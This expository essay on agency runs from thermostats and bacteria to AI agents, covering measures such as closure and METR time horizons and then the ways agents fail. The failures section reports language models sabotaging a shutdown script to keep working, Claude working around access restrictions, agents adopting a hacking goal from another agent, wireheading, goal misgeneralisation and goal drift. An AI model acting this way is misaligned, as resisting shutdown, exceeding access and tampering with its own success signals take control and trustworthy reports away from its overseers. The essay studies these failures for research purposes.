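In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) set a stricter condition, that a system must regenerate the structures that make its processes possible. This excludes the robot, which can't make new wheels or circuits. They call this property *closure* and argue that it has to be studied over time. A diagram of what depends on what isn't enough, because an enzyme works on one timescale and other processes repair or replace it on another. An agent must also anticipate, so its self-maintained organisation must adjust how it interacts with its environment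 before the relevant conditions arise. A thermostat corrects errors, but its designers fixed what it senses, what it controls and what counts as success.

Researchers could test for closure by disabling a part and checking whether the system restores it. López-Díaz and Gershenson also suggest a provisional index for the parts that connect a system's signals to their effects:

index = Σ W(i) m(i) f(i) / Σ W(i)

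W(i) is the weight of part i, meaning its importance to the system's survival. The value of m(i) is 1 if the system's own processes maintain the part and 0 otherwise, and f(i) is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Suppose a machine has a sensor with a weight of 0.2, a controller with 0.5 and a motor with 0.3. If all three matter to that link but the machine can rebuild only the sensor, it scores 0.2. An ordinary thermostat scores 0 because it maintains none of its own parts.

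This test also needs a frame, and López-Díaz and Gershenson require researchers to declare its boundary and timescale first. They treat closure as a hypothesis relative to that declaration. If the boundary included a repair technician, the thermostat's score would rise. Testing for self-maintenance therefore still depends on the observer's choices, but once researchers have made them, experiments can refute a claim of closure.

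Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, look for the source of a system's goals in its internal mechanism. They distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own acts. They object that Dennett's intentional stance lets us predict behaviour but doesn't explain what starts an act. This is true, but Dennett treats the pattern in behaviour and the machinery that produces it as separate questions.

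Their model has two layers. In simplified form:

next x = p(x, error)

next c = P(c, w)

Here x stands for physical quantities such as the strengths of connections between neurons, c is a list of symbols that spells out an equation, and w stands for other variables. The error measures how far the system is from satisfying the equation. The equation might be XY = YX, meaning that two neural networks give the same result whichever is applied first. Feedback adjusts the networks until the equation holds and the system settles. When the rule P changes the equation, the error returns and the system starts changing again without any outside trigger.

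This explains how a system could change its target, but not what makes the target its own. An engineer could write P as a timetable that swaps the equation every hour. Ohmura and colleagues concede that it isn't yet clear how a system determines "meaningful" goals internally. The separation into two layers also depends on which variables we choose. Some physical memory has to store c, and if we include that memory in x, a single law covers the whole system.

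### Whose goal does a thermostat have?

If real goals must come from self-maintenance, keeping the room at 20° is the owner's goal. The owner chose the temperature, and a cold room harms the owner but not the thermostat.

Dennett's essay gives a reason to doubt that the thermostat's goal is even about temperature. With a different sensor and output, the same control unit could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so by itself its only goal is to raise some quantity when it is too low. Dennett then imagines a thermostat that can also see people shivering, buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. The more such abilities it has, the fewer other jobs it could do without being rebuilt, and the stronger the case that its goal is about heat.

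An engineer can reply that the origin of a goal makes no difference to how well a system pursues it. Miehling and colleagues define functional agency partly as the ability to generate actions toward a given objective, whoever provided it. Two identical chess engines might both value a win at 1, one because a programmer chose that value and the other because it acquired the value through random changes and the deletion of engines that lost. They would play equally well, and knowing which was which wouldn't help an opponent. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't dispute this kind of point, since they expect conventional machines to combine high skill with low closure.

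The reply works as long as the goal stays the same. To predict whether the goal will change, we have to know what controls it. A thermostat's owner can turn its dial at any time, but a bacterium has no comparable control for switching off its need for food. Even so, the prediction depends on what controls the goal now, which may be unrelated to who first set it.

Barandiaran and colleagues also accept that some of a person's norms come from society. The person makes these norms their own by internalising and acting on them, and is then affected in some way by succeeding or failing. A goal is therefore not disqualified just because it comes from outside. On their account, the thermostat falls short because it has no stake in the result.

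*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* allows that different fields may need different concepts of agency, which seems right. A biologist who wants to know why bacteria have goals can't start from a model in which a programmer supplied the goals. An engineer who wants to know whether a room will stay warm with the window open needs to know the thermostat's setpoint and mechanism, but not where the setpoint came from.

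## Degrees of agency

Levine's scale runs from a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, through a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead, to a person, who chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. Levine asks what increases along this scale. At least six things could, and they don't all increase together. The chess engine looks further ahead than the thermostat, for example, but the thermostat can have more goals, because its owner can set the dial to any temperature.

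### Six dimensions and how to measure them

One dimension of agency is the range of disturbances a system can withstand. An experimenter can list disturbances, apply each one and count how often the system still reaches its goal, or measure the regret each time. The toy room's controller works fairly well with cold weather, an open window and guests, but not if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. This measure only makes sense for systems with more than one possible action, because otherwise a doorstop would score highly for holding a door open in any wind.

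Systems also differ in how far ahead they consider outcomes. In the toy room, an experimenter could forecast a cold spell for later and later times until the forecast no longer affects what the controller does now. A cold spell forecast for more than three steps ahead doesn't affect the controller that compares three-step plans, and no forecast affects a thermostat.

A world model can be more or less accurate, and it can cover more or less of the world. A chess engine, for example, has a perfect model of the rules of chess and no model of anything else. If a system states its predictions, an observer can compare them with what happens. Otherwise the observer has to infer them from the system's choices, and can estimate them more precisely when the system pursues goals that take more steps.

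An experimenter can measure the variety of goals a system can take on by assigning it many different goals and counting how many it pursues well.

The influence of a system's actions is harder to measure. One proposal is to use *channel capacity*, the most information that the choice of action could carry about a later outcome. Wilson and colleagues measured empowerment this way in their maze. A heater that can only be on or off has a capacity of at most 1 bit per step, while a chess position with 32 legal moves gives 5 bits. But channel capacity doesn't measure how important the outcome is, since a switch that launches a missile also has a capacity of 1 bit.

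The last dimension is the power to set or revise goals. An observer can record who or what changed a system's goal each time, but whether the change came from inside the system depends on where the observer draws its boundary. Levine mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They got this goal from another AI agent, not from a human. The goal therefore came from outside each of the hundreds but from inside the whole group, which includes the agent that supplied it.

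### Published lists

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published an early list of six traits of agency: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by the value of their outcomes), scale (sensitivity to distant effects), coherence and flexibility. In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed four dimensions for AI agents: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

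Everitt and several co-authors based a longer list on causal models. In their forum post, MacDermott and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler because he wants green grass. He has some *degrees of freedom*, since he can turn the sprinkler on or leave it off, and some *influence*, since his choice affects the grass. If someone replaced the lawn with grass that needs less water, he would probably water it less, which is *adaptation*.

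They divide adaptation into four dimensions. *Speed* is how quickly a system adapts. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. *Effectiveness* is how well it performs after a change, *robustness* is which changes in its environment it can cope with, and *retargetability* is which changes of goal it can cope with. The last two of their eight dimensions are *coherence*, meaning how similar the goals behind a system's different decisions are, and *self-preservation*.

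The three lists overlap only partly with the six dimensions above:

| | Ngo | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | MacDermott and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disturbances withstood | Flexibility | | Robustness |
| Looking ahead | Planning, scale | Goal complexity, in part | |
| World model | Self-awareness, in part | | |
| Variety of goals | | Generality | Retargetability |
| Influence | | Efficacy | Influence, degrees of freedom |
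| Setting goals | | Autonomy, in part | |

None of the lists has a separate entry for choosing one's own final goals, although that is what distinguishes the person at the top of Levine's scale. Ngo and the causal account include coherence, which the six dimensions leave out. Coherence doesn't follow Levine's scale either, since MacDermott and colleagues judge that DeepMind's AlphaGo is more coherent than a human but has far fewer degrees of freedom.

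MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether their dimensions are independent, and some probably aren't. A system that doesn't survive can't keep pursuing a goal, so self-preservation supports coherence. Adding the two into a total might therefore count the same ability twice.

### Control inside the system

In *Agency as Internal Control*, the philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea measure agency by a system's structure instead of its abilities. They start from the idea that a larger structure, which they call a field, guides every goal-directed thing within it. A dung beetle, for example, walks straight away from a dung pile by following polarised light in the sky. When experimenters fitted beetles with shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way.

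A system has agency to the extent that the guiding fields are inside it. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from the shore. A rip current carries one out, and the other swims out to escape some noisy children. Only the second swimmer's movement is the swimmer's own act, because a brain state (wanting peace and quiet) controls the muscles.

A system with more layers of internal control, and more of them running in parallel, is likely to have more agency. A falling rock has virtually no internal layers. A bacterium controls its flagellum, a beetle has many control systems for steering, feeding and repair, and a human has even more. Even a hurricane has a little agency, because its rotation shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

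Babcock and McShea reach the odd conclusion that a bacterium has less agency when it swims towards food along a gradient than when it is in water without a gradient, where nothing outside directs it. There, it wanders aimlessly and starves. They accept that more agency can leave an organism worse off, and argue that organisms do best with a moderate amount.

On most of the other measures, the gradient would raise the bacterium's score. In Wilson and colleagues' maze, for example, information from the cue raised the agent's score. Babcock and McShea seem to be measuring independence from the surroundings rather than the ability to get results. Their scheme is also hard to apply to software. The values that guide a chess engine's search do not form a larger physical structure that contains the search, so it is unclear how many layers the engine has.

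### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how AI agents are improving is the *time horizon*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

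Suppose a system's chance of completing a task is 1/(1 + t/h), where t is the time the task takes a person and h is the system's horizon. A system with a horizon of 16 hours would then have a 50% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a 4-hour task. Real success rates vary more among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it completed about a third every time and failed about a third every time.

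The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a system can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

Levine gives a horizon of about 16 hours as of May 2026, up from a few seconds in 2019. METR warned on its page that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. When METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and it had timed people on only 5 of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

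METR added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

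The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase in human time from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

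Horizons also depend on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Their 50% horizon on those tasks is therefore probably a few hours at most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is probably because METR's original tasks were self-contained and had answers that a program could check, whereas much real work depends on context that a newcomer lacks.

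The time horizon measures competence at tasks that someone else has chosen. It doesn't show whether the system has a goal, or which one. A model that wants to solve the problem and a model that only wants to pass the automatic check could have the same horizon, and a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. A chess engine would have a horizon of roughly zero because it can't write software, even though its goal is easy to identify. (Formal scores for goal-directedness deal with that question instead.)

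Some of METR's new tasks come closer to requiring models to decide what is worth doing. Models had to design tests of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough, although one model came close. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

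### Ranking four systems

The table ranks four systems on the six dimensions, with the world model split into accuracy and scope. A coding agent here means a language model with software that lets it edit files, run programs and read the results. The ranks are rough judgements, and 1 is the highest.

| | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess engine | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of disturbance withstood | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
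| Steps considered ahead | Joint 3 | Joint 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy of the world model | Joint 3 | Joint 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Scope of the world model | Joint 3 | Joint 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Variety of goals it can be given | 2 | Joint 3 | Joint 3 | 1 |
| Influence, in bits per action | Joint 3 | Joint 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Having a final goal of its own | Joint 2 | 1 | Joint 2 | Joint 2 |

The bacterium ranks first for handling disturbances because it repairs itself and survives many changes in its surroundings. The chess engine can answer any legal move but can't cope with anything else. The engine ranks first for looking ahead because it works through the consequences of each move. A coding agent's plan may cover far more work in less detail, so a looser way of counting would swap their ranks. In the last row, the bacterium ranks first because nobody assigned it the goal of finding food. A coding agent sets many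 intermediate goals, such as getting a test to pass, but people usually choose its final goal.

The coding agent never ranks below the thermostat and usually ranks above it, so it has more agency however we weight the dimensions. This isn't true of any other pair. Even the thermostat ranks above the chess engine in two rows.

To put all four on one scale, someone has to choose scores and weights. Suppose the chess engine scores 0.1 for resisting disturbances and 0.9 for looking ahead, while the thermostat scores 0.4 and 0. With equal weights, the engine scores higher, 0.5 to 0.2. If resisting disturbances gets 80% of the weight, the thermostat scores higher, 0.32 to 0.26. Neither weighting is a mistake. Someone who worries about an AI system that is hard to stop has reason to give most weight to influence and resistance to disturbances, while a biologist may care most about where the goal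 came from.

### Whether there is a threshold

Babcock and McShea hold that agency comes only in degrees, and they describe even a rock's agency as negligible rather than absent. MacDermott and colleagues require an agent to have at least two options, which excludes a doorstop but not a thermostat. It is harder to say whether a second threshold separates reactive controllers, such as thermostats, from agents.

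Adaptation is a good candidate for measuring degrees of agency. An ordinary thermostat never adapts when a cooler replaces its heater. Suppose another thermostat records whether the device warmed or cooled the room each time it was on, and uses the device for heating only if most of its last nine records show warming. After five steps with the cooler, most of those records show cooling, and the thermostat stops using the device for heating. A thermostat that relies on its last 99 records needs fifty steps.

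Suppose it is 5° outside, the room starts at 20°, and the cooler removes 1.5° per step. The room will have fallen to about 8° when the first of these thermostats stops, and to almost −10° when the second one does. There is a real difference between adapting and never adapting, but the second thermostat adapts and is still hardly more useful than an ordinary one.

There is also a real difference between systems that look ahead and systems that don't, but it can be impossible to see from outside. A fixed formula can supply exactly the same heat as a planner that predicts one step ahead. A forecast cold spell lets an observer distinguish only planners that look further ahead.

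These lines also divide the cases differently. A chess engine looks ahead, but its designers set its goal, while a bacterium has a goal of its own but, as far as anyone has shown, doesn't compare possible futures. Where to put a single threshold between controllers and agents therefore depends on which dimension someone considers essential. Adaptation seems the most useful dimension for predicting what a system will do in new conditions, because it determines whether the system will change its behaviour when its actions stop working.

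## How agents fail

An agent can fail because one of its parts is broken. It can also fail with every part working, by pursuing its goal when people want it to stop. The three accounts of agency are good at describing different failures:

| What goes wrong | Example | Account that describes it best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | A controller overcorrects, and the room swings more and more widely | Control |
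| Measurement | A thermometer reads 5° low, so the room is 5° too warm | Control |
| Tampering | A system warms its thermometer instead of the room | Prediction |
| World model | A drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address | Utility |
| Goal | An agent trained to reach a coin runs to the end of the level instead | Utility |
| Persistence | A controller heats against a window that someone opened to cool the room | Control |
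| Stability of the goal | A trading agent slides into another agent's mistakes | Control, in part |

### Corrections that make things worse

In the toy room, heat loss removes a tenth of any deviation from the settling temperature at each step, and the controller removes a share equal to its gain, so the deviation is multiplied by 0.9 minus the gain. If the device can cool as well as heat, a deviation of 1° develops as follows:

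| Gain | Multiplier | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 4 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50° | 0.25° | 0.13° | 0.06° |
| 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.60° | 0.36° | −0.22° | 0.13° |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.10° | 1.21° | −1.33° | 1.46° |
| 0.4, wired backwards | 1.3 | 1.30° | 1.69° | 2.20° | 2.86° |

With a gain of 2, the controller corrects in the right direction but by too much, so each correction leaves a bigger error than the one before. The swings eventually stop growing because the heater can supply only 0 to 3 units. When it is 5° outside, the room ends up alternating between about 18.6° and 20.1°.

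Late measurements make overcorrection more likely. If the controller acts on the temperature from one step earlier, the swings grow at any gain above 1, whereas with prompt measurements they grow only above 1.9.

A thermostat with reversed wiring cools the room when it is too cold and heats it when it is too hot. If the room starts at 20° and it is 5° outside, the room falls to 18.5° after one step, then to about 16.6°, and is colder than the outdoor air after six. This is positive feedback, which Wang and colleagues note can end in instability or a new equilibrium.

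Wang and colleagues also describe faults in the regulator that no feedback from the environment can correct. For example, a language-model agent might issue nearly the same command many times in a row because its reasoning is stuck in a loop. They recommend a second regulator that monitors the agent's record and changes the agent's strategy when the agent repeats itself.

The utility account is little use for diagnosing these faults. Any rule, including one with a gain of 2, is optimal under some utility function, so knowing that such a function exists doesn't help an engineer see that the gain should be lower.

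### False readings and tampering

The better a controller is at removing the measured error, the more exactly it reproduces its thermometer's mistake. An integral controller keeps adjusting its stored heat until the measured error is zero, so if its thermometer reads 5° low, it holds the room at 25° instead of 20°. When it is 5° outside, the same fault raises the settling temperature of the simple controller with a gain of 0.4 by only 4°, from 17° to 21°.

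A thermometer that sticks at 15° is worse. The integral controller runs the heater at full power because the reading never rises, and the room heats up to 35°. Powers's description of behaviour as the control of perception fits both cases well, because the controller regulates the reading, and the room temperature follows only as long as the reading is right.

A more capable system could produce a false reading itself. *Wireheading* means changing the signal that measures success instead of what it is supposed to measure. The name recalls experiments from the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through an electrode.

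The prediction account shows how this could happen, because it usually defines goals over observations. For the device whose goal was a warm reading and whose heater was unreliable, turning on the heater had an expected surprise of 0.545. Suppose the device could also make its thermometer read warm every time by holding a small lamp against it. Using the lamp would have an expected surprise of only 0.105. If neither action provides any information, the device uses the lamp and leaves the room cold.

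A utility maximiser would also warm the thermometer with a lamp if its utility depended on the reading. If its utility depended on the room's real temperature, it would have no reason to use the lamp, provided its world model included the fact that a lamp can warm a thermometer without warming the room. Without that fact, it might use the lamp by mistake.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is also a signal, and a system that valued the signal itself would have a reason to overwrite it. But, as Levine warns, trained agents often don't adopt the reward as their goal. They may instead value something that came with the reward, which causes a different kind of failure.

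### A sound goal with a false map

Levine's delivery drone has a harmless goal, but its map is wrong, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. The utility account describes this failure most clearly because it separates beliefs from goals. Correcting one label on the map would fix the problem, which changing the drone's goal would not do.

Feedback doesn't always reveal a false model. New measurements made up for the predictive controller's outdated rate of heat loss, but they may not help the drone. If the drone measures only its distance from the coordinates on the map, the measured error falls to zero as it reaches the highway.

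Wang and colleagues suggest treating all prior knowledge as hypotheses that observation might refute, since documentation goes out of date and environments change. An agent should begin with low-stakes actions that test its model before it does anything consequential. The drone, for example, could hover and check its camera for a doorstep. This would help only if its world model included what a delivery address looks like, so that it could recognize a highway as unexpected.

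### Measures that come apart from goals

Sometimes a system achieves the goal it was given, but the goal was a poor stand-in for what people wanted. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

Levine's example is a content recommender meant to benefit its users. Its developers leave "benefit" undefined and instead measure the time people spend on the platform. Time spent may be a reasonable sign of benefit when users choose between a good documentary and a dull one. But a recommender that searches millions of items for the longest viewing time will also find content that holds people's attention by making them angry or anxious. The more thoroughly it searches, the more it favours items that people spend a long time on without benefiting.

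Another case is the forecaster that was measured on accuracy and caused bank runs because they were easy to predict. Levine's hypothetical tool for proving inequalities is a less dramatic example. It has a high success rate because its benchmark consists mostly of short, standard problems, but the mathematician who uses it needs to prove one difficult lemma.

### Goals that training leaves open

An agent trained on a correct measure may still not learn the intended goal. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this as the agent doing well in the new conditions by some other utility function, but very badly by the one its developers trained it on.

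In the paper's example, a system uses labels that are always right to learn to judge whether code is correct. The system might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what label a human engineer would give it. Both policies are perfect in training, but they differ on code written to fool the engineer.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. As *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts, the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another experiment, an agent learned to visit spheres in the right order by following a red expert. It later followed a red "anti-expert" through the spheres in the wrong order, despite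 the penalties.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes a case of an agent mistaking a means for an end. A simulated mouse needs keys to open chests. In the test levels it can reach at most three chests, so a fourth key is useless, and a mouse that keeps collecting keys gives them too much priority.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's training history affects what it pursues later. They placed agents in random mazes on an 8-by-8 grid, each containing one of twelve possible objects, which came in three colours and four shapes. An agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it, and an episode ended after 200 steps.

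Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one object each, for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave them another 96 agents. To find out what all 108 had learned to pursue, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 276 pairs, some with colours and shapes that no agent had seen, and ran each pair 100 times.

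Agents chose fairly consistently between objects even when training had taught them nothing about which to prefer, as when an agent trained only on red crosses had to choose between a blue cross and a red ring. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with a bigger difference meaning a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

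The preferences depended on the order of training as well as on the objects:

| Trained to reach | What the agent preferred in the tests |
| --- | --- |
| Red crosses | Crosses, much more than red objects |
| Red diamonds | Red objects, much more than diamonds |
| Blue diamonds, then red crosses | Crosses, but still also blue objects and diamonds |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | Red objects; it valued crosses much less than the first agent did |

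Shape generally mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Goals from the first stage persisted even when they brought no reward in the second. In the last row, the agent already valued red, which was enough to lead it to red crosses, so it had little need to learn about their shape.

Brown and Young also built a simple mathematical model of how these values change during training. The model, which has 57 fitted numbers, predicted the preferred object in nearly nine out of ten clear-cut cases across 298 agents. Some of these agents had trained with distracting objects in the maze.

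The experiment used small networks in a deliberately simple world. The test mazes have no right answer, because nobody told the agents whether colour or shape mattered. The experiment therefore shows how training settles a goal that was left unspecified, and the result is a failure only if the developers intended one of the two. It also shows that consistent preferences are not evidence of a correct goal, because a utility function fits the agent that prefers red objects about as well as the one that prefers crosses.

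### When people are the disturbance

A regulator opposes any change that moves its variable away from the setpoint, regardless of who or what caused the change, or why. Suppose it is 5° outside and someone opens a window to cool the room. The integral controller doubles its heat from 1.5 to 3 units per step and brings the room back to 20°.

A thermostat doesn't resist when someone turns the dial, because the setpoint is outside the loop it regulates. It doesn't resist being switched off either, because it has no model that predicts the room will then get cold. A system with a broader world model might predict that people are about to stop it. If its goal gave no weight to their wishes, it would have the same reason to prevent this as to close an open window, which is to keep the room warm.

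Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction, for example to reach data that required a token or a fee.

Persistence of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that a system values its own survival. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working. When other researchers later stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance largely disappeared. The models had apparently treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the task because the original instructions didn't rank the two.

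### Errors without a pattern

So far, each failing system has had a stable goal or setpoint. But an AI system might also fail without pursuing anything consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of this kind. They gave models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose two controllers are meant to hold a room at 20°. One always holds it at 23°, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. The other holds it at 17° half the time and 23° the other half. Its average is 20°, so its bias is 0, but the temperature is always 3° from that average, so its variance is 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of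 the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which here is 0 for the first controller and 1 for the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open-weight models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the split.

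In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because hard questions need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but less consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. As the models grew, their remaining errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions they became less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance.

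Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number but did not change the bias. Averaging works for an exam question, but an agent usually can't undo an action in the world and try again. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance tends to build up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, which is also the control account's argument for feedback. They expect advanced AI's failures at complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

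### What inconsistent errors say about goals

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence has little to do with the usual meaning of incoherence. Error-incoherence is a fraction, so it doesn't measure the size of the errors. A nearly perfect controller that strays between 19.9° and 20.1° gets the highest possible error-incoherence score. A rock counts as perfectly coherent because it never varies. The post also argues that the results on scale tend to go against the paper's emphasis, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments.

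In a reply to the post, one of the researchers accepted some of these points and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researchers have since replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in much of the paper.

Neither varied nor consistent errors show whether a system has a goal. The corridor robot sometimes slips the wrong way, so its failures vary even though its goal is always to reach the star. A student who always misremembers the same formula makes a consistent mistake without having a wrong goal. A system that hid its goal and answered every test question correctly would leave no errors to analyse.

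*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports consistent mistakes. Models including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3 had to follow tangled paths in a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence between 41.7% and 74.3% of the time, depending on the model. Random slips would rarely coincide like this, so much of the error was systematic. But it would be odd to conclude that the models were pursuing a wrong goal.

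The finding about longer reasoning has another possible explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may justify only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make several look plausible. In that case, the questions themselves would make answers vary more with longer reasoning, whichever model was answering. The comparison of short and long attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

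Graham and colleagues give two further reasons why a coherent system might vary its answers. The question may be ambiguous, or the system may have no preference between the answers. The second possibility is relevant to the finding that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries above those in others. When researchers added a neutral option to such comparisons, GPT-4o chose it every time.

To rule out both explanations, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or obvious good answers. They asked each model every question 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. An even split between two positions counts as two, and an uneven split counts as fewer than two. The standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question.

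Models with narrow extra training described themselves much less consistently. GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times it was asked who it was, but a version that researchers had trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. This inconsistency makes it hard to say what such a model's goal would be.

Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most of the usual measures of consistency improved with scale. They don't claim to have shown that the standard models are coherent, because their test is built to detect only glaring contradictions. The test also uses short questions, so it doesn't cover long tasks.

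Newer models are steadier in choices about risk too. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a certain amount between 5 and 15. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.49, close to its average payoff of 10. Answers also varied less from run to run in newer models. Among four current models, the standard deviation was at most 0.034 tokens for three of them and 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. (Mikaelson and colleagues call Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but a larger standard deviation means less stability.)

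Newer models are more consistent, probably because they more often calculate the expected value. This makes them look more like the maximisers the utility account describes, but only in small, explicit gambles. Their consistency also has a drawback, since some of these models ignored legal and moral details that should perhaps have changed their choices.

### Drifting away from a goal

Preference cycles and inconsistent answers can appear within minutes. *Goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over a long task, is slower. Arike and colleagues tested for it with a simulated stock-trading job in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They found that every agent they tested drifted more when it had to adapt over a long period under pressure to do something else.

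In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. They instructed each agent to maximise profit, but during the task they gave it news and messages urging it to favour companies with low emissions. The drift score was in effect the share of the money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the other models hardly did.

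The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure before, but they continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Some others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively.

In a related test, the agents first had to reduce emissions and later switch to profit. After a takeover, many bought profitable stocks with new money but failed to sell the old environmental ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. Vague instructions explain some of the other failures. GPT-5-mini in particular did much better with a more explicit prompt. All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier.

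The control account describes part of what goes wrong. A thermostat's setpoint is on a dial that nothing happening in the room can move. A language-model agent's goal is usually a passage of text, followed by a growing record of what the agent has seen and done, and all of this text influences its next action. Wang and colleagues describe drift as a failure to regulate the goal itself. They suggest repeating the original instructions at intervals, monitoring how far the agent has strayed, and using a separate, slower process to revise the goal when the task has really changed.

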